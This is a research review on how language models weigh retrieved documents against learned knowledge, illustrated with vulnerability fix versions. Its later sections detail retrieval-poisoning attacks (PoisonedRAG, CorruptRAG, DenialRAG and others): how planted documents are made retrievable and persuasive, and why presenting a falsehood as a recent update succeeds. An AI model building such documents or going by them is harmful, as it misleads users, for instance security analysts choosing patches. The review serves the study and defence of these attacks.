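None of these experiments tested famous vulnerabilities as a separate group, but models probably know them better than obscure ones. *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Kandpal and colleagues that models do better on subjects that occur more often in their training data, and a flaw like the one in Log4j has had years of news coverage. Fame may also affect how likely a model is to keep its learned answer when a document contradicts it.

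More training text isn't necessarily better, as the changing advice about Log4j suggests. Al Haddad and colleagues tested whether exposure in training helps, using 192 CVEs published before the training cutoffs of three small models and 192 published after. The models received a description of each flaw and judged, among other things, whether anyone was exploiting it and whether an attack could be automated. If exposure helped, the models should have scored higher on the older CVEs.

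The average F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases and has a maximum of 1, was slightly lower for vulnerabilities from before the training cutoff (0.39) than for those from after it (0.44). The researchers suspect that outdated reports in the training data interfere with the models' judgement. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference had a p-value of 0.075 and the test treated 144 combinations of model, prompt and question as independent although they all used the same vulnerabilities. Newer CVE records also tend to have longer descriptions, which could produce the difference on their own. Still, the result suggests that having seen a vulnerability in training doesn't give a model a large advantage once a description is in the prompt.

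Models have shown low recall of less famous CVEs in tests. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 14 percent in the kernel test. If that roughly estimates p, the share of questions a model can answer alone, a perfect memory check could raise the situated faithfulness score by at most 0.07. This figure is only a guide, because identifying code is a different task from recalling a fix version. The recall tests also used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may remember more.

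For vulnerabilities disclosed after the training cutoff, p is close to zero for facts such as the affected versions. The model can still produce an answer when asked. If an experimenter records that answer as the model's "memory" and then supplies a contradicting document, the experiment measures how easily the document changes a guess.

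## What makes a model follow the document or its memory

Researchers have mostly studied knowledge conflicts with general facts, such as capital cities, film directors and news events, often taken from existing question sets. They first ask a model a question without a passage, to find out what it learned in training, and then ask again with a passage that gives a different answer. Whether the model follows the passage or its memory depends heavily on how the passage is written, how well the model learned the fact and the instructions in the prompt.

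### Swapped names and fluent passages

Two early studies appear to contradict each other. In one of them, *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. The researchers tested T5, a language model they had trained to answer questions from retrieved passages, and counted only questions it had answered correctly from the original text. After the swap, a version trained on general questions rarely gave the new name more than half the time, and it returned to the original name in up to 20 percent of cases. A version trained on news questions returned to the original name in up to 75 percent. The remaining answers matched neither name.

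Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, got nearly the opposite result by having ChatGPT write the false passages from scratch. Both studies use a measure called the memorisation ratio:

M = m / (m + d)

Here m is the number of answers that match the model's memory, and d is the number that match the document. When the prompt contained two false passages and nothing to support the learned answer, the ratio on trivia questions was 3.7 percent for ChatGPT and 8.9 percent for GPT-4.

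Much of the difference comes from how the researchers made the passages. Xie and colleagues also tested passages with swapped names, and the same models often kept their trained answers. In one example, the altered text called London the capital of the United States but later mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. Swapping names leaves contradictory clues like this one, which a false passage written from scratch can avoid.

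T5's training also affected whether it followed the passage or its memory. Longpre and colleagues trained it on retrieved passages that did not always contain the answer, and the worse the retriever was, the more often the trained model ignored a passage. When they added swapped passages to the training data, the memorisation ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5 to 2.6 percent. The measurements in both studies are now out of date, because nobody would build an assistant on these models today.

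Xie and colleagues also tested a case that resembles a search returning both an old and a new advisory. When the prompt contained one passage supporting the learned answer and one contradicting it, GPT-4's memorisation ratio rose to 65 percent, and to about 80 percent for the most popular subjects. With two false passages and one supporting passage, it was still 50 percent. The order of the passages hardly affected GPT-4, but Llama2-7B's ratio went from 33 to 83 percent when the false passage came first instead of the supporting one.

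### One sentence against a learned answer

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that researchers had been comparing different situations as if they were the same. The study tested five newer models on 450 trivia questions, using 9,970 calls. Most questions were about creative works, such as who directed a film. The "document" was a single sentence that stated a false answer as fact.

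| Condition | What the model received |
|---|---|
| No document | The question alone |
| Lone sentence | The false sentence, then the question |
| Reminder | "You said" and the model's earlier answer, then the false sentence and the question |
| Prior commitment | A conversation that already contained the question and the model's own answer, then "New source disagrees", the false sentence and the question again |
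| Document only | An instruction to answer "Based ONLY on document", the false sentence and the question |
| Own knowledge | An instruction to "Use your own knowledge", the false sentence and the question |

The full own-knowledge instruction also warned that the document might contain errors. The next table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. The two conditions with instructions used 100 of the questions.

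| Model | Lone sentence | Reminder | Prior commitment | Document only | Own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 94 | 85 | 100 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 98 | 84 | 100 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 70 | 73 | 100 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 80 | 53 | 100 | 71 |

A single sentence with no supporting evidence changed nearly every answer from four of the models. It may work so well because it contains no further details that could reveal it as false. Llama's figure is lower partly because some of the false answers were absurd, such as an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE being the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

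Reminding Claude or GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer had less effect than the prior-commitment prompt, which placed that answer in the conversation as the model's own reply. Jeripity Venkata suggests that these models treat a reminder as one more thing the user has told them. But the prior-commitment prompt also included a statement that a new source disagreed, which the reminder did not, and this may account for some of the difference.

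After prior commitment, DeepSeek adopted the false answer in 53 percent of its replies, gave neither answer in about a quarter, and kept its original answer in roughly a fifth. Giving neither answer is different from resisting the false sentence, though an analyst might well prefer a hedged reply.

The study, which has a single author, tests invented sentences about stable trivia, so its percentages may not hold for real documents. Its text also contains mistakes, so the results tables are a safer guide. For example, the discussion gives 94.6 percent as GPT-5.5's rate on famous facts after prior commitment, but the results table lists 94.6 percent for obscure facts and 71.0 percent for famous ones. Some of the references are also wrong.

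### Famous facts, obscure facts and guesses

Jeripity Venkata measured a subject's fame by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Fame had little effect on how often Claude followed the false sentence when it stood alone. But when Claude had already committed to an answer, it followed the false sentence on 95 percent of questions about obscure subjects, 88 percent in the middle group and 72 percent for famous subjects.

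The study also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of following the document change with fame. For Claude the coefficient is −0.391 for each unit of the natural logarithm of page views. Ten times as many views add about 2.3 units, which multiplies the odds by

e^(−0.391 × 2.3) ≈ 0.41

Suppose Claude follows the document 95 percent of the time (odds of 19 to 1) at a given number of page views. At ten times the page views, it would follow the document about 89 percent of the time (7.7 to 1), and at a hundred times, about 76 percent (3.1 to 1). The decline was similar for the other models except Gemini, whose three groups differed by less than three points.

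But a model is also less likely to know an obscure fact. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered 62 percent of the questions correctly, Claude 52 percent and DeepSeek 40 percent. Many of the "trained answers" were therefore wrong, and some were probably guesses, which a model would probably give up easily. Llama's results fit that explanation. In the reminder condition, it followed the false sentence on 83 percent of the questions it had originally got wrong and 57 percent of those it had got right. The other four models showed only small differences. The study's main regression didn't control for whether the original answer was correct, so the study can't separate the effect of a fact's fame from the effect of the model knowing it.

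A subject's fame may not reliably predict whether a model follows its memory or the document. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models on contradictory statements about capital cities. Seventeen of them followed their memory clearly more often for countries whose names are common in written text. The effect was absent in Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. The researchers suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even rare facts firmly, or that their estimate of how often a country's name occurs may not match Qwen's training data.

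False passages misled three models more often when they concerned events after the model's training cutoff. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) paired questions about news events with fluent false passages. Its basic prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and told it to give the answer it believed correct if they disagreed. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 43 percent of events before its cutoff and 92 percent of events after it. The rate rose from 34 to 81 percent for o4-mini and from 80 to 93 percent for DeepSeek V3.

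The older and newer events also differ in subject and difficulty, so not all of the gap comes from the cutoff. But without a document, the models answered at most 10 percent of the newer questions correctly, so they knew little that could contradict a false passage. An assistant answering a question about a vulnerability disclosed last week is in a similar position.

### What the prompt asks for

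The instruction had the largest effect of any factor in the three-regimes study. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the false sentence every time, even on famous facts. When told to use their own knowledge, the three commercial models followed it on 6 to 12 percent of questions, but Llama and DeepSeek followed it on more than half. Gemini's answers hardly changed after prior commitment, but it almost entirely stopped following the false sentence when told to ignore the document, which shows that it could answer from memory but used the text by default.

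Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found in *Task Matters* that instructions work less well when the task is harder than repeating a sentence. They first checked which answer each model favoured across several wordings of a question, then built tasks around that answer. The model had to copy a sentence from a passage, or answer using only the passage, only its own knowledge, or both. The passages either agreed with the model's favoured answer or contradicted it, plausibly or absurdly.

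In Sun and colleagues' tests, the conflict hardly affected copying. But when models had to choose an answer using only the passage, every model did worse if the passage contradicted what it had learned. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that matched its training. Jeripity Venkata's result of 100 percent probably differs because of the task. In that test, the answer was in a single sentence, so following the instruction was close to copying. Sun and colleagues used longer passages and multiple-choice questions, which could require some inference.

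Longer passages also weakened the opposite instruction, to answer from the model's own knowledge. Under that instruction, GPT-5.2 was right 89 percent of the time when the passage agreed with what it knew, 72 percent when the passage was absurd, and only 34 percent when the passage was plausible but contradicted what it knew. Telling a model to ignore the text therefore does little to protect its answers on such questions.

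Telling a model to check a document can make it perform worse. In one prompt, called Verify, Lai and Huang told the model to check whether the passage was sufficient, consistent and trustworthy, but also to use it as the main basis for its decision. On events before the cutoff, GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers rose from 43 to 75 percent, and o4-mini's from 34 to 87 percent. A well-written false passage can be consistent. Accuracy on true passages also fell, from 92 to 63 percent for GPT-5.1, mostly because the model declined to answer.

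Lai and Huang tested which part of the prompt was responsible by telling models to prefer the passage, without asking for a check. On 902 recent questions, this raised adoption in all five models tested, and o4-mini's rate rose from 82 to 97 percent. Adding the check lowered the rate again, though only to 96 percent for o4-mini. The prompts also differ in wording, but the pattern suggests that the instruction to prefer the passage is the harmful part.

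A different prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to prioritize its own knowledge. It restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had lost under Verify, and it changed accuracy with true passages by less than a percentage point on events before the cutoff. But these questions ask about past events, whose answers don't change, so the results don't show how the same instruction would affect a model that learned Log4j 2.15.0 as the fix and then received a corrected advisory.

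### Size, wording and surrounding text

Fouilhé and colleagues gave their 31 models short prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The study repeats and extends earlier work on smaller models, and adds five other kinds of fact, including athletes' sports and the authors of books. Across all of them, larger models were more likely to answer from memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of learned answers. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that every larger model used memory more than every smaller one.)

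Some of this is because larger models know more. When the prompt contained no false statement, the smallest model in the Pythia family recalled 13 percent of the facts and the largest recalled 53 percent. Several of the small models recalled no book authors, so when one of them repeats the false author, the document is not overriding a memory.

The wording of the prompt could matter more than the size of the model. With the question-and-answer prompt above, Qwen3-14B never chose the learned capital. When an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of Poland is" replaced the question, it chose the learned capital 95 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time without "Of course". All three prompts contained the false statement. A test using only one of them could have made Qwen3-14B appear to have almost no resistance to the false statement or to be nearly immune to it.

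All 31 models were more likely to give the false answer when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens supported it than when it was stated without one. The median increase was 19 percentage points and the largest was 57. The result agrees with the older finding about fluent passages and extends it to newer open models. Adding unrelated text had no consistent effect. Inserting a passage on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised one Pythia model's use of the false answer from 29 to 93 percent and lowered another model's by 39 percentage points.

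The additional training that turns a model into an assistant had no consistent effect either. It reduced answers from memory by 13 points on average in the Qwen family, but the Instruct versions of the Ministral models answered from memory 21 points more often than the untuned versions. All models received plain text to continue, without the formatting that a chat product adds, so the exact percentages don't describe deployed assistants.

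A false answer could still influence a model when the text denied it. When the statement read "is not London" instead of "is London", the smallest Pythia model behaved almost the same, while the largest chose London 42 points less often. Similarly, an advisory might mention 2.15.0 only to explain that it was an incomplete fix, and a weak model could mistake it for the fixed version. Current assistants are far larger than these Pythia models and are probably much better at handling denials.

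Where a claim appears in the prompt can also matter. *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested six older models with one passage in the user's question and a conflicting one among the retrieved texts. The false passage misled the models more often when it came from the user, in extreme cases up to three times as often. If newer models behave the same way, an analyst who mentions having read that 2.15.0 fixes the flaw could make the model less likely to follow a correct advisory that the retriever found.

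### Whether the model mentions the conflict

An analyst could cope with a wrong choice more easily if the assistant pointed out that its sources disagreed. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B do this. They wrote false passages for 86 questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time without a passage. This avoids the problem of guesses in the trivia study.

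In multiple-choice tests on these questions and on two existing collections, the models usually adopted the false answer, except in the collection with the most obviously absurd passages. Only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. Every model was much more likely to keep the right answer when it mentioned one, though Gemini and Qwen sometimes pointed out the conflict and then chose the false answer anyway. Gemini and the two open models also noted conflicts more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, so a chat product that hides the reasoning would hide those warnings.

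Luo and colleagues then gave the models practical tasks, such as drafting a leaflet from a false document. Claude refused more often than the others, while GPT-5.4 usually completed the task and corrected the claim. As the false claims became more plausible, the share of responses that mentioned a problem fell from nearly all to about a quarter. The models had no standing instructions from a developer, so an assistant told by its developer to report conflicts might mention problems more often. None of the experiments covered here includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

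### Inside the model

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that bring information from earlier tokens to the place where the model is about to write the next one. A head gives every earlier token a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1, and combines what it reads from them:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here aᵢ is the weight on token i and vᵢ is the information the head takes from that token. The model adds the head's output to its internal state, which it later uses to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

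In the Poland example, a head that puts most of its weight on "London" makes London a more likely answer. Another might draw on what the model associates with "Poland" and make Warsaw more likely. Researchers call the first a context head and the second a memory head. Sun and colleagues report that Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) identified such heads and proposed switching off or altering those that cause the conflict.

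According to Fouilhé and colleagues, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that a slight change in the degree of conflict can make a head switch roles. This can happen because a head recalculates its attention weights for each prompt. "Context head" describes what a head mostly did on the prompts the researchers tried, and the same head can support the learned answer when the text changes. Li, Chen and Tong also found that the effects of altering several heads don't simply add up. Switching off one "memory head" is therefore not a reliable way to make an assistant follow corrected advisories.

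Fouilhé and colleagues looked for the layer at which the outcome becomes visible. They used a method called the logit lens, which converts the internal state after each layer into word probabilities, as if the model had to answer at that point. For each layer they calculated

Δ = log P(document's answer) − log P(learned answer)

A positive Δ means that the document's answer scores higher than the answer from memory. In all the model families, a clear gap between the two appeared only in the second half of the layers. The method detects the preference only once it can be read as words, so it may already be fixed in earlier layers in a form that the method cannot convert.

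Using the method on version numbers would take some care because the researchers compared only the first token of each answer. That works for Warsaw and London, but 2.15.0 and 2.16.0 may both begin with the token "2". Δ would then be zero whichever release the model was about to recommend.

### Version numbers and severity scores

None of these experiments used a software version or severity score as the disputed answer. Longpre and colleagues came closest by including dates and numbers. When they replaced a date or number with a word or name, T5 still gave the original answer at least 83 percent of the time on questions like those in its training. But those replacements made no sense as answers, as a different version number would, so the result gives no reason to think that models keep a remembered version number more often than a remembered name.

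A lone passage should also determine a model's answer almost every time when the answer is a version number, and the effect may be stronger there. Models remember few individual records, so they usually have little to weigh against the text. A changed version number is also hard to notice. A reader who doesn't know the release history would see nothing odd in "upgrade to 2.16.0" and couldn't use common sense to work out that 2.17.0 is the better choice. If plausible claims draw fewer warnings, as Luo and colleagues found, assistants will seldom question a wrong version number.

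Severity scores are different because a model can partly check them against the description. A page that describes remote code execution but rates the flaw 3.7 contradicts itself, much like a passage about London that mentions the Washington Monument. The contradiction might lead a model to distrust a false score, but it might also lead it to distrust a genuine, only partly updated NVD record. None of these studies tested either case.

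An instruction to "use only the document" should matter for vulnerabilities too, since it doesn't depend on the subject. An assistant with that instruction would probably copy a stated fix version, even a false one. Deciding what to install is harder, because it may require combining the advisories for one CVE and the next. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that learned answers would interfere more often there, even with the instruction.

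It is less certain that a model would follow its memory of a famous vulnerability over a retrieved document. In the trivia study, the many texts about a famous film all named the same director. Texts about Log4j are just as plentiful, but they differ on whether to install 2.15.0, 2.16.0 or 2.17.0. Jeripity Venkata tested whether frequent edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, predicted how well models resisted false sentences, and found no effect. But those edits mostly concerned facts that had not changed, and Jeripity Venkata expects that facts that do change may behave differently.

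Prior commitment can arise when an analyst asks which release fixes a flaw, gets an answer and then pastes in an advisory that contradicts it. The trivia experiment suggests that the assistant will change its answer somewhat less readily in this situation, but the pasted text in that experiment was always false. If the assistant kept its earlier answer despite a corrected advisory, it would make a stale-memory error. ClashEval, which includes true documents that contradict wrong answers, and a study using real documents are more relevant to that case.

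Anyone who runs these tests on CVE records also needs to grade the answers carefully. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grading with that of people on 50 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people and 0.90 among the people themselves. GPT-4o sometimes marked answers wrong because they contradicted what it had learned, even though they matched the reference. A grader that had learned 2.15.0 could likewise mark an assistant wrong for correctly reporting 2.16.0.

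## How one planted document changes an answer

In most of those experiments, the researchers put the false passage into the prompt themselves. An outside attacker can only leave a document on a wiki, forum or website and wait for the retriever to pick it up when somebody asks the right question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack of this kind, and much of the later work on planted documents reuses its questions and its measure of success.

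### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

The attacker in PoisonedRAG chooses a set of target questions and a false answer for each. They can't read the collection that the assistant searches or send questions to its language model. They can only add a few documents per question, for instance by editing Wikipedia, publishing fake news or, as an insider, writing in a company's own knowledge base. Zou and colleagues write the attacker's goal as an optimisation problem:

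maximise over Γ: (1/M) · Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]

Here Q₁ to Q_M are the target questions and R₁ to R_M are the false answers. D is the original collection, Γ is the set of planted documents, and E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is the set of k passages that the retriever returns for Qᵢ from the combined collection. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives the false answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the share of target questions on which the attack works, which researchers call the attack success rate.

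The attacker can't solve the problem directly, because that would mean trying out texts on a model and a collection they can't see. Zou and colleagues therefore replace it with two conditions for each planted document:

- **Retrieval:** the document must be among the k passages that the retriever returns for the target question.
- **Generation:** a model that receives the document as its only context must give the false answer.

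A planted document must be easy to find and must also carry the false claim, and these goals can conflict. A document that merely repeats the target question would rank very high in a search but contain no answer. PoisonedRAG addresses this by joining two pieces of text, P = S ⊕ I, where S makes the document easy to find and I carries the false claim. The attacker has a language model write I and can test it on that model. This took about two attempts per document on average.

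How the attacker chooses S depends on what they know about the retriever. In the black-box version they know nothing about it and use the target question itself as S, since no text is closer to a question than the question. In the white-box version they have the retriever's weights and search for the S that maximises the similarity between the question and the finished document:

S = argmax over S′ of Sim( f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I) )

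The functions f_Q and f_T turn the question and the document into the lists of numbers that vector search compares.

An experiment that tested each piece on its own shows that both conditions matter. The questions came from Natural Questions, a standard dataset answered from Wikipedia, and the attacker planted five documents for each question.

| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
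|---|---|---|
| Question only (S) | 100% | 3% |
| False claim only (I) | 48% | 69% |
| Both (S ⊕ I) | 96% | 97% |

The complete attack also reached 99 percent on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 91 percent on MS-MARCO, whose passages come from web pages. The three collections held between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, and the paper's headline result is 90 percent success with five planted texts per question. Knowing the retriever's weights made little difference, with white-box rates of 97, 94 and 90 percent across the three collections.

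The result is less surprising than the size of the collection makes it sound. The retriever returned five passages per question and the attacker had planted five, so between 89 and 100 percent of what the model read was false, and the passages hardly conflicted with each other. When Zou and colleagues had the retriever return 50 passages, so that only about a tenth were planted, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell to 41 percent, which is still high for such a small share of the evidence.

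The attack is also hard to spot. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 non-target questions using the same collection. The system retrieved planted documents for 0.3 percent of them, and none of the answers changed, so a user who never asks a target question would see nothing wrong.

### From five documents to one

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that an attacker can rarely plant enough documents to outnumber the genuine passages, and that a cluster of planted documents is easier to detect than one. For most of the 50 Natural Questions queries they examined, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the right answer. The rest were on topic but didn't answer the question, so a single planted document often has to outweigh only one or two passages.

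The CorruptRAG attack plants one document that describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as confirmed by newer data. One version uses a fixed template, and another has a language model rewrite it as ordinary prose. The comparisons below use the rewritten version.

*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that a lone false document fails because models prefer answers that several passages repeat and answers that match what they learned in training. The paper's attack, AuthChain, is designed to overcome both preferences with a document that covers every element of the question, attributes the false answer to a respected institution and gives a recent date. Its average success rate across six models was 87.0 percent on HotpotQA, 81.5 percent on MS-MARCO and 77.8 percent on Natural Questions.

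Three attacks from the second half of 2026 focus on how the planted document treats the true answer. Earlier designs mostly avoided mentioning that answer, presumably because naming it might remind the model of what it learned in training. The document in *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) instead names the true answer, rejects it and gives a reason why older sources supposedly got it wrong, in 100 words or fewer.

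The attack in *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer story in which invented events overturn the old answer and several supposed authorities agree on the new one. It succeeded on 61 to 91 percent of questions, but in much easier conditions. The models had only 4 to 8 billion weights, and in the Natural Questions test the system searched fewer than 130 genuine passages instead of 2.7 million. Each figure also comes from a single run. Varying the number of supposed authorities from 5 to 25 made little difference to the success rate.

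Lu and colleagues' figures do help to separate the two conditions. A success rate is roughly a product:

success rate ≈ P(retrieved) × P(false answer, given retrieval)

On MS-MARCO, the retriever ranked a planted document in the top five for only 66 percent of questions, and the attack succeeded on 61 to 63 percent. The ratio suggests that the small models gave the false answer more than nine times out of ten once they had the document. Low success rates on MS-MARCO may therefore be due more to the retriever missing the document than to the models rejecting the false answer.

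*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the least confrontational version of this attack. The planted document presents the true answer as what the records used to show, then reports a correction to those records. The attacker also questions the assistant beforehand to learn which sources it relies on. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the attack succeeded on 82 percent of Natural Questions and HotpotQA questions and 40 percent of MS-MARCO ones. The preliminary questioning may add little. Without it, the success rate fell by nine points on Natural Questions and five on HotpotQA, neither a statistically significant difference, and rose by one point on MS-MARCO.

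### What the document says about the true answer

*DenialRAG* contains the broadest comparison of single-document attacks. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five attacks on eight models and three question sets, with 100 questions for each combination and no defence in place. The retriever gave the model five passages. The "bare assertion" attack, a one-document version of PoisonedRAG, only states the false answer. The "instruction" attack gives the model a command instead of making a claim.

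| Planted document | Four cheaper models, average | Four frontier models, average | GPT-5.5, range over the three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion (PoisonedRAG) | 55% | 43% | 30–46% |
| Claimed authority (AuthChain) | 74% | 49% | 29–47% |
| Instruction | 78% | 58% | 53–57% |
| Claimed update (CorruptRAG) | 77% | 65% | 69–91% |
| Rejection of the true answer (DenialRAG) | 84% | 53% | 31–44% |

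Zhurekbay and colleagues' "frontier" group consists of GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some of these models are no longer near the frontier, and none are among the strongest available at the end of 2026.

With 100 questions, a rate near 50 percent is uncertain by about ten points either way, so many of the small gaps in the table could be due to chance. For GPT-5.5, the gap between a claimed update and everything else is too large to attribute to chance. The claimed update succeeded on 76 percent of Natural Questions, 91 percent of HotpotQA and 69 percent of MS-MARCO questions, compared with 46, 46 and 30 percent for a bare assertion.

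GPT-5.5's results for the bare assertion also look low compared with the trivia experiment, in which the model followed a false sentence 98 percent of the time when it received no other text. In this experiment, the model also received up to four genuine passages, the retriever may sometimes have missed the planted document, and the researchers had kept only questions that the system could answer correctly. The genuine passages probably account for much of the difference. If so, retrieving several independent sources may help protect an assistant from a planted document.

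On smaller models, however, genuine passages gave little protection against a planted document that argued for the false answer. Zhurekbay and colleagues placed the DenialRAG document in the prompt with up to 19 genuine passages. Mistral-7B gave the false answer to 87 percent of questions when the planted document was alone and 93 percent when it appeared with 19 genuine passages. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 86 to 83 percent. They did not repeat this test on the larger models.

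Newer models didn't always resist better. Averaged over the three question sets, DenialRAG succeeded on 52 percent of questions with GPT-4o, 69 percent with GPT-5.2 and 40 percent with GPT-5.5. The plain instruction worked more than 90 percent of the time on GPT-5.2 in every set, and a little over half the time on GPT-5.5.

Zhurekbay and colleagues removed parts of their document one at a time to find which mattered most, and tested each version on Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Removing the rejection of the true answer lowered the average success rate by 20.5 points on Natural Questions (to 58.5 percent), 12.6 points on HotpotQA and 18.2 points on MS-MARCO. The mean drop of 17.1 points was the largest from any change they made. Keeping the rejection without naming the rejected answer lowered the rate by about nine points. Shortening the explanation to one sentence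 lowered it by only three points on two of the datasets and seven on the third.

Rejection doesn't make planted documents more effective against every model. On GPT-5.5, which was not in that test, the full DenialRAG document did no better than a bare assertion. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a flat contradiction against its memory. A claimed update is harder to check this way because the old answer may have been right when the model learned it, and its memory can't show whether anything has changed since.

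Zhao and colleagues also varied how the planted document treats the true answer, using Llama 3.1 8B. Their full document, which concedes the true answer but says a correction has replaced it, succeeded on 82 percent of questions from Natural Questions. A version that told the same correction story but denied the true answer succeeded on 73 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.078). Omitting the true answer lowered the rate to 60 percent, and also removing the correction story lowered it to 55 percent. Mentioning the true answer and explaining it away clearly helped on this model, but the evidence that conceding it works better than denying it is weaker.

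In *PURPOSE*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) exploit the fact that a model can't use what it learned in training to refute a claim about a later change. Their document leaves the known facts intact and adds an invented recent event that changes the answer. With GPT-5.2 and no defence, it produced an unambiguous false answer on 57 to 83 percent of questions, against 30 to 56 percent for a bare assertion. On the same model, PARADOX, an attack that assumes the attacker can see some of the documents the target system returns, matched it on MS-MARCO and beat it on the other two datasets.

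Most of these questions have answers that don't change. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' worked example, the question is how many episodes there were in a television season that finished years ago. If a claimed update can change GPT-5.5's answers to questions like this, it could be at least as effective on questions whose answers do change.

### Counting a success

Most of the figures above come from substring matching, in which a program counts an attack as successful if the model's reply contains the attacker's false answer. This method is easy to run and repeatable, but it counts a reply such as "one document claims 24, but the other sources agree on 23" as a success for an attacker who wanted 24.

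In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) planted one PoisonedRAG passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions and had Llama-3-8B answer without any defence. The false answer appeared in 60 replies, but a second language model judged that only 35 replies endorsed it and was uncertain about 9. On Natural Questions, the false answer appeared in 64 replies, and the second model judged that 42 endorsed it. Dahal and Xiong also read 20 replies that substring matching counted as successful attacks only after they switched on a defence. In 14 of them, the model had mentioned the false claim only to question or reject it.

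In 2024, Zou and colleagues checked substring matching against human readers and found it reliable. For GPT-4, substring matching gave 97 percent and the human readers 92 percent. For PaLM 2 the human count was a point higher, since a model can also adopt a false answer in words the program doesn't recognise. The two findings are compatible because Zou and colleagues planted five documents and asked for short answers, so their models had little reason to discuss a disagreement. When one planted document appears among several genuine ones, a careful model has a disagreement to discuss, and substring matching may count that discussion as a successful attack. The problem is probably worst for the most cautious models, so GPT-5.5's true rates may be lower than those in the table.

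Three teams tested the same attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, and their results give an idea of how much the method matters. All the figures are for one planted document with no defence, and each range covers the three question sets.

| Planted document | Zhurekbay and colleagues, substring matching | Lu and colleagues, model as judge | Zhao and colleagues, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion (PoisonedRAG) | 47–56% | 22–34% | 14–34% |
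| Claimed authority (AuthChain) | 75–83% | 55–80% | 33–63% |
| Claimed update (CorruptRAG) | 66–75% | 61–77% | 49–65% |

The studies differ in setup as well as counting. Each team rebuilt the attacks itself. Zhao and colleagues reused PoisonedRAG's questions, while the other two teams drew their own samples, and Lu and colleagues searched much smaller collections. But under both judges, the bare assertion is much less effective, while the claimed update remains fairly effective. Wang and colleagues, who also used a judge, found that their own kind of update worked better than a bare assertion on GPT-5.2. So the advantage of presenting a falsehood as an update doesn't seem to come from substring matching, even if the exact percentages do.

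Judges make mistakes too, but apparently few. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 150 of their judge's verdicts by hand and agreed with 98 percent. Wang and colleagues agreed with their judge on 293 of 300 verdicts.

The choice of questions also affects the figures. Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack, to be sure that a false answer came from the planted document. Replies can contain the attacker's answer even without a planted document. When nothing was planted in Dahal and Xiong's HotpotQA test, a prompt urging caution reduced the number of replies containing the attacker's answer by 13 out of 100. At least 13 replies must therefore have contained it without the prompt, probably in part because some questions name both possible answers. Zou and colleagues did not filter their questions, and their system answered only 70 to 83 percent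 of them correctly without an attack.

Counting only the questions that the system had answered correctly seems to lower the rates slightly. When Zhao and colleagues did this, their rate fell from 82 to 79 percent on Natural Questions, from 82 to 78 on HotpotQA and from 40 to 38 on MS-MARCO. But this filter removes every question for which neither the collection nor the model could supply the right answer. A question about a vulnerability disclosed yesterday may well be of that kind, and a planted document would then determine the answer more easily.

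The standard question sets may make the attacks look stronger than they are. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks on five such sets and on ten expanded versions of them. The attacks did well on the original sets but significantly worse on the expanded versions.

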